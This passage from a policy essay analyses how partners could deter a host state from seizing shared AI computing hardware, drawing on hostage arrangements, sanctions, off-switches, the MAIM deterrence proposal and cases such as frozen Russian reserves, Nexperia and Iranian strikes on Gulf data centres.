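An American host would be harder to punish for a different reason. The United States designs the leading AI chips but relies on foreign factories and machines to make most of them, so in principle its partners could cut off its supply. But by the same Epoch AI estimate, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, so the suppliers would lose their biggest customer. The US government could also retaliate by withholding chip designs and the software used to create them. The Netherlands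 or South Korea might well decide that sanctions would hurt its own industry more than the host.

Smuggling and trade with third countries would weaken any cut-off. Felbermayr and colleagues describe how Russia made up for much of its lost trade by selling oil to China and India. Chips are easier to control than oil because they come from fewer places, but they are small and valuable, which makes them easier to smuggle. A host could also rent computing power abroad through a company that hides who the customer is.

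The greatest weakness of sanctions is timing. Suppose the seized hardware is initially worth 10 a month to the host, and its value falls in proportion to the host's share of the world's computing power. If that share halves every nine months after a cut-off, the host collects about 130 in all, half of it in the first nine months. If the partners spend nine months arguing while the host buys enough chips to keep its share, the host collects another 90 before the decline begins, for a total of 220. A secret stockpile of chips that lasted nine months would have the same effect. This is the strongest case for agreeing on a cut-off in advance, because each month of delay in this example adds 10 to the host's total.

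The calculation assumes that the host's share of the world's computing power matters, but for some purposes a certain amount may be enough, however much everyone else has. A company might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but Barnett points out that a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. Researchers also keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware, and Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A host that kept up with this research could train better models on its ageing chips each year, even as its share of the world's hardware shrank.

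If the seized system can find weaknesses in other countries' networks or speed up weapons research, the host might use it to do so within weeks. The host could also use the system to design chips and improve its own factories, to end the chip shortage caused by the sanctions sooner than the partners expected. A host that believes this will work has little reason to fear losing a supply of chips two years from now.

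## Can each side hold assets the other cannot afford to lose?

Mutual hostages can deter a seizure if each side would lose about as much as it could take, and if neither can make good use of what it takes. This balance is hard to keep while computing power grows quickly. In the closest recent cases, governments acted even though the other side held their assets, but the holder could use those assets to bargain afterwards.

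### Chips on foreign soil

Patell and Guest suggest several ways to back an American promise of restraint. One of the more speculative is escrow, in which an independent third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps its word. A host of shared AI hardware could similarly place some of its own chips abroad and lose them if it seized the shared ones.

The parties would have to decide when the owner gets its asset back. If they fix a date, the owner can wait until then and break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest an asset that its owner can use while it is in escrow, so it can stay there indefinitely. AI chips fit well because a developer can use them over a network from another continent, while the host state can still cut their power or seize them. Alternatively, the holder could return the asset a set time after AI reaches an agreed level of ability. Other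 states could use that time to negotiate or catch up.

A drawback of remote use is that whoever controls the building may be able to copy the data the chips are processing. Recent Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that physical access might defeat this protection, and that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre could withstand serious attacks by a capable state. A careful host would therefore do its secret work at home and send routine work abroad, so it could lose the chips abroad without much harm.

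An asset large enough to deter an aggressive state may also be politically impossible to pledge. The largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so chips worth $50 billion would equal about four weeks of that spending. Patell and Guest add that a sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country made rich by powerful AI. They suggest increasing the amount as the owner's economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The original Declaration of Independence would keep its value, but a president seems very unlikely to give up a decisive advantage to get it back.

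A strong owner might also recover its asset by force. Patell and Guest propose a partial remedy, in which the holder destroys the asset as soon as it notices a breach. The owner would then have to break its promise and overpower the holder at the same time, which is harder than doing either alone. The host of a shared data centre, for example, would have to seize it at home and storm another one abroad on the same day. But a holder that acts at once has no time to check whether the breach is real. Once it has destroyed the asset, it also has nothing left to bargain with, and a host that has lost its chips abroad has less reason to give back the ones it seized.

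Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to any of this today, and they do not claim that it should.

### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose putting the chips in a data centre in a neutral country, under the control of a third state or an international institution. Both rivals would inspect and monitor it, and nothing would normally enter or leave unless both agreed. The centre's main purpose would be to check that each side's AI complied with an agreement without revealing secrets to the other. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data.

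Harack and colleagues also consider training and running AI at such sites. A state that left the agreement would have to leave part of its computing power behind, which would make its promise to stay more believable. The rivals could move their chips there gradually and in lockstep. If two states each plan to move 40 chips in ten rounds of four, and one stops partway, the other will have moved at most four more chips than its rival.

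A neutral holder has less reason than a rival to invent a breach. It might still use its position to ask for favours, so Harack and colleagues suggest having verification sites in several countries, so that no host could extract much by threatening to shut its site down. They also accept that any state can seize a building on its own territory. A neutral host could therefore seize the hardware too, although a small state would probably gain less from it than a great power.

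The right to destroy everything at a shared site is poorly suited to punishment. If two rivals each have 40 chips there, and one destroys all 80 to punish the other, it also loses its own 40. The threat would be more believable if each side had a switch that affected only the other's chips.

### Two states that host each other's chips

States could instead host each other's chips without a third party. Suppose states A and B each own 100 chips. Each keeps 60 at home and places 40 in the other's territory, using those 40 remotely. If A seizes B's 40 and B responds by seizing A's 40, each still has 100. If the seized chips work equally well for their new holders, B's response cancels A's gain but leaves A no worse off than before.

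Now suppose that locks, missing keys and lack of technical support make a seized chip worth only half as much to whoever takes it. After the exchange, each side has the equivalent of 80 chips. Both are worse off because a chip is worth more to its owner than to the side that seized it. Williamson's advice to choose a hostage of little use to its holder applies here too.

Suppose A hosts *x* of B's chips and B hosts *y* of A's. A captor gets a fraction *w* of each seized chip's value, and *h* is the chance that A loses its chips in B after seizing B's. A's expected gain from a seizure is then *wx* − *hy*. With 40 chips on each side, *w* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.8, this is 20 − 32 = −12, so A refrains. The calculation leaves out the other threats and the benefits of staying in the agreement. Each later row of the table changes one feature of this first case.

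| Case | A expects to capture | A expects to lose | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal holdings of 40 | 20 | 32 | −12 |
| A hosts 60 of B's chips and places 20 in B | 30 | 16 | +14 |
| A values its chips in B at a quarter of their full worth | 20 | 8 | +12 |
| B would take A's chips with probability 0.4 even if A behaved | 20 | 16 | +4 |
| Captured chips keep 90% of their value | 36 | 32 | +4 |

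When holdings are unequal, the state that hosts more chips is tempted to seize them. If A hosts 60 of B's chips, it would lose by seizing them only if it had at least 38 of its own in B. If A has only 20 there, it may not need to seize anything to get its way. B knows it would lose far more than A if the arrangement broke down, so A can threaten to end it whenever the two disagree.

A may care little about its chips in B because they are old or because it has many others. Suppose A starts with 100 chips and leaves 40 of them in B while its total doubles every nine months, roughly the pace of recent growth in AI computing power. After 18 months, those 40 are only 10 percent of its total. An agreement should therefore specify the share of its computing power that each side keeps with the other, instead of a number of chips, and require owners to replace old chips.

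B may also want A's chips for itself. If A thinks B will probably find an excuse to take them, A protects less of its property by keeping its word. In the example, a 40 percent chance of losing its chips anyway is enough to make A seize B's. Seizing raises that chance only to 80 percent, so with equal holdings A would be worse off seizing only if *w* were below 0.4. Locks help here too, because they lower *w* for both states.

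After a seizure, B also has to decide whether to use A's chips or destroy them. If it uses them, both sides end up with the equivalent of 80 chips. If it destroys them, A still loses 40 chips but stays ahead, 80 to 60. Destroying them is safer if A might take them back, but a state that fears falling behind more than it wants revenge will prefer to keep them.

The same arithmetic applies to Intelsat for AGI, where half of the computing power would be in the United States. If ownership followed votes, the United States would own chips abroad equal to 26 percent of the project's total, and its partners would own chips in the United States equal to 24 percent. With *w* at 0.5 and *h* at 0.8, the United States would gain 12 points from a seizure and lose about 21, so on chips alone it would do better to keep the agreement.

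That changes if the United States values its chips abroad at less than about 58 percent of their full worth. It might well do so, because it already has most of the world's AI computing power and could replace lost chips more easily than its partners could. The calculation also excludes the trained model, which may be worth more than all the chips.

### Shares in a company

Investors can also be hostages if a seizure would ruin something they own. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a system in which one or more widely held companies develop AGI. Bostrom presents it as an option to compare with others and does not claim to be strongly convinced of it. In his main example, people and governments around the world buy shares in an American company, with each country limited to perhaps 20 percent. The company places a significant part of its data centres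 abroad, as far as security allows. If the United States broke its promises to investors, other governments could seize the data centres on their territory as a last resort.

This resembles reciprocal hosting, but Bostrom also expects political and business leaders in the host country who own part of the company to oppose its expropriation. Multinational companies similarly take prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with uncertain rule of law. Local ownership could help restrain a leader who would gain personally from a seizure that harms the country, because other powerful people would lose money and have a reason to object.

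Foreign shareholdings make seizure more attractive, because they give the host more to take. Suppose the company is worth 1,000 and foreigners own 40 percent. The host government could seize it, pay its own citizens 600 and give the foreigners nothing. Influential shareholders in the host country would have no reason to complain. Partners would be better protected if the host's citizens and pension funds owned data centres in partner countries. If the partners seized those in retaliation, the host government could not compensate its citizens so cheaply.

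Bostrom also thinks AGI companies may be more vulnerable to nationalisation than weapons makers, because AGI companies might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame them for job losses.

### Russia's reserves

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its central bank had roughly $640 billion in reserves, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of that within days. The risk of losing this money did not prevent the invasion, and few hosts of AI hardware could offer a hostage as large.

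Before Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments threatened severe sanctions but did not publicly say that they would freeze its reserves. In March 2022 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody predicting the sanctions had imagined a freeze. If Russian leaders had put the chance at one in ten, their expected loss would have been $30 billion instead of $300 billion. High energy prices then gave Russia a record current-account surplus of more than $220 billion that year, which made the loss easier to bear. The invasion is therefore only weak evidence that a hostage named in advance by a treaty would fail to deter, though a government prepared to fight a major war might have ignored that too.

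Much of the money is still in Belgium, at Euroclear, a company that holds securities for banks and governments. It held €204 billion of frozen Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to a report on the Russian state news site Vesti, *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов от активов* (Мамаев, 2026). The assets earned €3.6 billion in interest in the first nine months of the year, and the European Commission has received about €8 billion of such income since 2024. This income gives the holders a financial reason to keep the assets frozen.

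EU governments have been much more reluctant to take Russia's assets outright. In December 2025 they considered using the assets to fund a loan to Ukraine, but Belgium feared that it might have to repay Russia, and the governments agreed to borrow €90 billion themselves instead. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, says that no amount of capital would let the company withstand a one-sided confiscation, according to Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). She adds that foreign investors have begun to doubt the EU's respect for the law. Russia's central bank is also fighting in Belgium's courts. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports that the bank's lawyers want a bailiff to seize documents at Euroclear's headquarters that they think would show improper coordination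 with EU institutions.

A state that held a host's chips might face similar pressure from other foreign companies with property in its territory, because they would want to know whether their own assets were safe. The host would expect this and lower its estimate of *h*. The state could reassure those companies more easily if the host had signed a treaty that clearly listed the reasons for forfeiture.

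Freezing an asset at least leaves something to trade for a settlement. Until December 2025, the EU's freeze on Russian assets ended every six months unless all members renewed it, so one government friendly to Russia could have released the money. The EU then changed the rule so that the assets stay frozen until governments vote to release them. Partners could apply the same rule when freezing a host's chips, so the host could not get them back by winning over a single partner.

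### Aircraft in Russia

Russia also held hostages. When the war began, its airlines were flying more than 400 aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies and worth about $10 billion. This did not deter European governments from imposing sanctions, which obliged the owners to end their leases by 28 March 2022. Two weeks before that deadline, Russia allowed its airlines to register the aircraft in Russia. The owners recovered some of them, but most stayed in the country.

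The aircraft belonged to leasing companies, not to the governments that imposed the sanctions. The companies claimed on their insurance and sued when the insurers refused to pay. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that insurers covering war risks had to pay. AerCap, the largest leasing company, won about $1 billion. Russian insurers had also begun paying for some of the aircraft in 2023, with money from the Russian state. These payments gave the airlines a clear right to planes that the owners might otherwise have had impounded abroad.

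Chips that a host keeps abroad could be a poor hostage if they belonged to well-insured private companies. The host's government could seize the shared hardware and leave the insurers to pay for the chips lost abroad. Partners could require the government itself to own the chips in escrow, or at least forbid it to compensate the owners.

The aircraft were also very useful to Russia. Sanctions cut off official spare parts and maintenance, but airlines kept most of the fleet flying by taking parts from some planes to repair others and by importing parts through third countries. In the example's terms, *w* was high. The leasing companies could not disable an aircraft from Dublin, whereas the owner of a chip might be able to lock it remotely.

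### Nexperia

The Dutch government took over major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia in September 2025. This case is a closer parallel to shared AI hardware because each side held a part of the business that the other needed. Factories in Hamburg and Manchester made the wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are built, and a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, turned many of them into finished chips. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

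That dependence did not deter the Dutch government, but it later gave China a way to put pressure on it. When China banned exports from the plant and carmakers ran short, the minister suspended the order after seven weeks.

It did not work completely, because the minister was not the only one who had taken control away from Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner. A Dutch court had separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put almost all of the company's shares under outside management, and the minister could not reverse those decisions. Partners who hold a hostage should therefore know which people and institutions in the host country would have to act to undo a seizure.

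More than a year later, the two sides are still in court. On 11 November 2026 Dutch judges ordered Wingtech not to obstruct the officials they had appointed to run Nexperia, who may now ask investors about buying a stake. Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million but maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). In August a court in Dongguan had frozen 2.14 billion yuan (about $300 million) of Nexperia's assets. Each country's courts can easily enforce their orders only against property in their own country. In July the two governments agreed that they should help the companies settle the dispute through talks, according to Wang's *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (2026).

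Both sides have meanwhile become less dependent on each other. The Chinese business worked with local manufacturers to replace European wafers and began early production in July and August. Its head predicts that its three main product lines will have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year, according to Yicai Global. Evertiq reports that the Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers. Once both have finished, neither will be able to do the other much harm by withholding its half.

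This took little more than a year because Nexperia makes simple chips that several companies know how to produce. States could not replace advanced AI chips as quickly, so a hostage that depended on them should remain effective for longer. But any state that holds half of a production chain has a reason to build the other half before a dispute begins, and its partners might wrongly conclude that it is preparing a seizure.

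Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70 percent of their value this year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs in Nexperia Control* (2026). Wingtech was Nexperia's foreign owner, so its losses put little direct pressure on the Dutch government. Bostrom's model might have given more protection if influential Dutch investors had also owned part of Nexperia.

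### American chips in the Gulf

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. American companies plan to run much of their computing there, and a host government could seize their chips or cut off the electricity. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over American decisions during a dispute. The United States would find it hard to escape that leverage because moving such facilities is expensive.

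The Gulf states would also be taking a risk, because they depend on the United States for new AI chips, the software that runs on them, and much of their defence. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises* calls the relationship "asymmetric interdependence", in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf states need American technology to diversify their economies.

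Which side has the stronger hostage depends partly on how long a dispute lasts. A host can switch off a data centre in minutes, while a ban on new chips takes months to hurt the host. In a two-week crisis, the Gulf state would have the advantage. Over two years, the United States probably would, because most of its computing power is at home and the Gulf state could not easily find another supplier. That would change if American companies moved their largest training clusters to the Gulf, because those clusters would take a long time to replace.

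Whether chips in the Gulf can serve as hostages also depends on who owns them. In November 2025 the US government authorised sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Gulf states can hold hostage only the chips that American companies own there, not those that Gulf companies have bought, although Washington can still withhold new chips.

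The agreement with the Emirates contains something close to reciprocal hosting. The Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. That would give Washington Emirati property to freeze if an Emirati government seized American chips. But it could also make seizure more tempting for the United States, which would have more foreign property within reach.

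American experts generally want to preserve their country's advantage. CNAS (2025) recommended continuing the Gulf partnerships, with safeguards to keep either state from overtaking the United States in computing power. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes AI infrastructure in the Gulf as a tool of American influence that is fragile unless the United States can enforce the terms. If the advantage lasts, it may deter a Gulf host from seizing American chips, but it leaves the Gulf states with little to restrain Washington.

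American chips in the Gulf would do little to stop the United States from seizing a shared project at home. Patell and Guest want the chips held in a jurisdiction the owner has little control over, but the Gulf states rely on American protection. If the United States cheated Germany and Japan, an Emirati government would be very unlikely to confiscate Amazon's chips in response. A third party could also destroy the chips first. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the region in March 2026.

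China would be more willing to punish the United States, but Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and would not place a large share of its own there. The states most willing to punish an owner by taking its chips are usually the ones it trusts least. Germany and Japan might be a workable compromise, since they are American allies and would also be victims of the seizure. To retaliate, however, they would have to shut down American companies' data centres while hosting American troops.

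## Can partners credibly threaten to destroy seized hardware?

Partners who cannot safely retaliate against a host's property abroad could threaten to disable or destroy the hardware it has seized. The threat is most believable when they can switch the chips off remotely, because doing so risks no war and can be reversed. A threat to launch a military strike on a powerful host's soil is much less believable. Both threats deter much less once the host has copied the model weights and has other chips to run them on.

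### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this threat is meant for rivals who share nothing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described an order they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if a state were about to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) alone, its rivals would be frightened enough to sabotage the project first. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try.

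The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. States would begin by spying on each other's projects, then move to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them. At the top of the ladder, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI. States would explain the ladder in advance so that a rival does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war and has several chances to stop.

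Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted states to put data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill few people. In a more settled version of MAIM, rivals would share off-switches so that they could halt a dangerous project without attacking it. States would also avoid shielding their data centres, since rivals would fear a project they could not stop. The three thought it impractical to bury a large data centre, largely because of its size and heat.

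MAIM is deterrence by denial, because the sabotage comes before the rival has its superintelligence, and it raises *d* in the host's calculation. Despite the similar name, it differs from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear threat to hit back after an attack. MAIM is also partly a prediction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads the original argument as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and therefore stop a rival by force.

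### A version for jointly controlled chips

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal that no government has adopted, applies MAIM to computing power that states control together. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the chips for advanced AI in a few facilities, and members would use its models for approved purposes. A member that broke the rules would lose access first to the best models, then to all advanced ones, and finally to computing power in general.

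Those penalties would do little to deter a host whose soldiers already occupied the building, so members would have two further powers that don't depend on the organisation. A minority of them, about 30 percent in the proposal's illustration, could switch the hardware off remotely. If the host still kept the hardware, any state with the means could attack the site, which would be placed far from any city to allow for this. Members could use the same powers if somebody captured the organisation itself.

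A low voting threshold makes it hard for a host to protect itself by winning over a few partners. Suppose there are ten members, and each of the host's nine partners would vote to switch off a seized site with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A 30 percent rule requires three votes, which the partners would reach 91 percent of the time. A two-thirds rule requires seven, which they would reach only 9 percent of the time.

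The rule has to count members, not their investments. In Intelsat for AGI, the eight smaller founders together have only 15 percent of the votes, so to reach a 30 percent threshold by investment they would need almost half of the votes set aside for later members. If members are counted equally, any three of the nine founders could act, but three unhappy governments might switch everything off to get their way on some other question. The strategy leaves room for a higher threshold, possibly above 50 percent.

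The planners of 1946 wanted to disperse atomic plants, whereas this approach gathers the chips in a few places. That makes them easier to count, switch off and, if necessary, bomb. But a host that defeats the off-switch gets a large part of the world's advanced computing power, while in a dispersed system it would get only its own portion. Whether concentration helps therefore depends on how reliable the switch is.

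### Four objections to MAIM

Critics have attacked MAIM on several grounds, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered them in September 2025.

Some critics focus on red lines, the acts that would trigger an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a state knows when it has been attacked with nuclear weapons. AI, by contrast, improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no humans involved. They add that a line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. They concede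 that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague. An intelligence recursion is a better threshold, but a company can hand its research over to AI a little at a time, and a foreign government might not notice when people no longer played a meaningful part.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a key assumption in plans of this kind, which is that others can see dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. David Abecassis has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines, which would leave more time to respond. They also say that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide whether to attack based on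 a spy's report.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat would stop anyone. A state loses its programme whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored several warnings, its rivals would at least know how determined it was. In practice, they don't believe that a state expecting sabotage would go ahead.

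Rehman's group also fears escalation, since a state acting on wrong intelligence might attack too early. The group calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think that description better fits the bid for superintelligence, and they regard sabotage as self-defence. Without an agreed escalation ladder, they say, a country like Russia might lose hope of disrupting its rivals and choose preventive war. Their argument assumes that the race is happening anyway; if it isn't, preparing to sabotage other countries' projects could help start one.

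### What is easier when the hardware is shared

Two of these objections are weaker for shared hardware. A seizure is an act, often carried out by soldiers or by decree, and the partners can define in advance what counts as one. They would know without spying if the host expelled their guards, and they already know where the building is and how many chips it contains because they paid for them. A host can still take control in small steps, but the partners can compare its actions with a treaty, whereas no treaty sets how fast a rival's AI may improve.

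The objection from Rehman's group is also somewhat weaker here, because a host has something to lose. A host that stays loyal keeps its share of the computing power and of the partners' money. If denial is the only threat, the host refrains when S, the value of staying in the agreement, is at least (1 − *d*)V, where *d* is the chance of denial and V is the value of the prize. A rival outside any agreement gets little from halting, so its S is close to zero and only near-certain sabotage would stop it. With S at 100 and V at 400, a 75 percent chance of denial is enough to deter a host, though a much larger prize would require a much higher chance.

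Partners who use an off-switch also have a stronger legal case than a state that sabotages a foreign company, because they would be stopping their own chips under an agreement the host signed. That may be why a host would refuse to sign, as MacAskill feared the United States would with his kill switches.

If the chips run until they receive an order to stop, the host can protect them by cutting the cable, but doing so would stop chips that need continuing permission from abroad. This second design is safer against seizure, but an ordinary network failure could also stop the service for everybody who depends on it. Permissions that last several days would allow time for repairs, but they would also give the host several days of use after a seizure.

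Like the other locks, a switch may only delay the host, and the partners would then be left with the threat of physical attack.

### What Iran's strikes did to Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and on 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby explosion damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider that large. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

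The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and some of the firefighting caused water damage. Amazon's Emirati region has three availability zones, which are groups of buildings meant to take over from each other after a fire or a power cut. Two of the three failed together. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual recovery plans didn't work because they are designed for the loss of one zone at a time.

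Recovery was slow. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted at the end of April. In July Iran attacked Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles. It claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub there, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Amazon gave no date for restoring either region.

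An attacker without a modern air force disabled data centres for more than six months in a country with good air defences. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, notes that security at such sites is designed mainly to keep intruders out. A data centre is also easy to damage indirectly, because it stops when it loses power or cooling. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that today's AI projects are vulnerable.

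The parallel is limited because Iran was already at war and had little left to lose by attacking. The strikes show what a state can do, but give little evidence of whether a partner would dare to do the same. The targets were also ordinary cloud sites built for business customers, whereas a host planning a seizure would expect an attack and could put air defences around the building beforehand.

The attacks also did not frighten the Gulf states into giving up their AI plans. Emirati firms have continued work on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, although Iran has threatened the data centre that OpenAI planned to use there. Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that the strikes did not scare away foreign investment, but by September OpenAI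 had still not signed a lease in Abu Dhabi.

The Emirates are now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A host in a dangerous region has a legitimate reason to bury shared hardware or surround it with air defences, but the same measures would protect it from the partners after a seizure. The partners could refuse to pay for them, which would leave their own chips exposed to a third country's drones, or accept them and rely more on the off-switch, which works just as well underground.

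### Copied weights and scattered chips

Most of Amazon's customers eventually got their operations running again elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still copy. Partners who want to deny a host the use of a model may therefore achieve little by destroying a building.

A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single small drive. A connection of ten gigabits per second can send that across the country in under half an hour. If the host can read the weights, it will finish copying them before the partners can agree on a response. Destroying the site would then deprive the host only of the chips, a loss that matters if running the model takes a great many of them.

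The host can also move the chips. A rack holding 72 of Nvidia's recent processors weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so ten thousand processors weigh less than 200 tonnes, or about eight lorry-loads by weight. The new location would need electricity and liquid cooling on an industrial scale, and satellites might detect its construction. But a host that already has its own data centres could make room in them.

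Suppose the prize is 300, as in the first example. Of this, 200 comes from running the model on whatever chips the host has, and the other 100 from the computing power at the seized site. The partners are 90 percent sure they can wreck the site. The last column of the table assumes the other threats are the same as before, so staying in the agreement is worth 100 to the host, and it loses 130 on average from punishment and the lost hostage together.

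| What the host has done before the attack | Effective chance of denial (*d*) | Value of seizure to the host |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot read the weights | 0.9 | −100 |
| It has copied the weights | 0.3 | 80 |
| It has copied the weights and moved a third of the chips | 0.2 | 110 |

The attack is equally likely to succeed in every row. In the first row, it takes away nearly everything the host would gain by seizing the hardware. In the last row, the host does better by seizing the hardware than by staying loyal, so it would do so even though the partners could almost certainly destroy the building.

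Being able to lock the weights is therefore more useful to the partners than being able to bomb the hardware. If they can erase the keys at once, a later strike only has to stop the host from training something new on the chips, which would take the host months. Without that ability, the partners would have to strike within minutes, which no group of governments is likely to authorise.

### A host with nuclear weapons

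States have bombed other states' nuclear plants. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and it attacked Iranian sites together with the United States in 2025. None of those three countries had nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China, the states most likely to host the largest AI projects, both do.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy gives several reasons to think a nuclear-armed host would not answer a strike on seized hardware with nuclear weapons. Ukraine has repeatedly struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. Most nuclear states reserve their weapons for threats to their existence, and a government that used them would lose most of its allies. A strike would also come only after trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage had failed, so it would not come as a surprise. Finally, the host would have to consider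 how a nuclear-armed partner, such as France, could retaliate.

This makes a strike conceivable, but Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion when it took the risk. A partner that had lost its share of a data centre would have to choose to start a war. It would also be attacking something the host believed might decide its future, which is close to the kind of threat that nuclear states say they would answer with nuclear weapons.

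In Intelsat for AGI, the only founder with nuclear weapons besides the United States is Britain, whose submarines carry missiles from a stock shared with the Americans. An American president is unlikely to worry about a British or Dutch air raid on Texas. Against such a host, partners would have to rely instead on their switches and keys, the supply of new chips and whatever assets they hold.

A threat to strike would be more credible against a small host without nuclear weapons, and partners could take that into account when choosing a site. They would also need to consider who protects the host. A raid on a data centre in the Gulf might kill Americans and so bring in the United States.

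### Destroying one's own investment

Partners who destroy a seized site also destroy something they paid for, which makes the threat less believable. But their loss is smaller than the site's full value, because the host has already taken it and they might not get it back. If the partners' share is worth 100 and they see a 40 percent chance of recovering it by negotiation, destroying it means an expected loss of 40. If they switch it off instead, they lose only the computing power they miss while they negotiate, which is another reason the switch is the better threat.

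A host can make its partners more reluctant to destroy seized hardware by continuing to supply each of them with its usual share of computing power. Their hospitals, banks and ministries might by then depend on the AI running on that hardware, and governments that destroyed it would have to explain the consequences to their own voters. Amazon's customers could move because the company had data centres in other regions. Partners likewise need spare computing power abroad, or the host will hold their public services hostage.

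Strategists have argued over a similar threat in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris published "Broken Nest" in the US Army War College's journal, *Parameters*. They doubted that the United States could still defeat an invasion of Taiwan, and proposed making the island not worth taking. Taiwan would threaten to destroy the plants of TSMC, its largest chipmaker, as soon as China invaded, and the United States would plan to evacuate the engineers. Chinese industry relied on TSMC, so it would run short of chips in the middle of a war. To make the threat believable, McKinney and Harris suggested a mechanism that would destroy the plants automatically once an invasion was confirmed.

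Critics answered that the threat was unnecessary. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could run the plants after taking them by force, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Others pointed out that Chinese leaders want Taiwan mostly for reasons other than chips, so they might invade even if they expected the plants to be destroyed. It is also hard to believe that a Taiwanese government facing defeat would destroy the livelihood of the people it was about to leave behind.

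The idea also offended Taiwan, the ally it was meant to help. When the American congressman Seth Moulton mentioned it at a conference in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister replied that his forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's facilities.

The critics' first two points are weaker for an AI data centre. Unlike a chip plant, a seized data centre can keep running without support from foreign suppliers, so the partners need some way to stop it. And a host that seizes AI hardware mostly wants the hardware, so the prospect of its being destroyed weakens the host's main motive.

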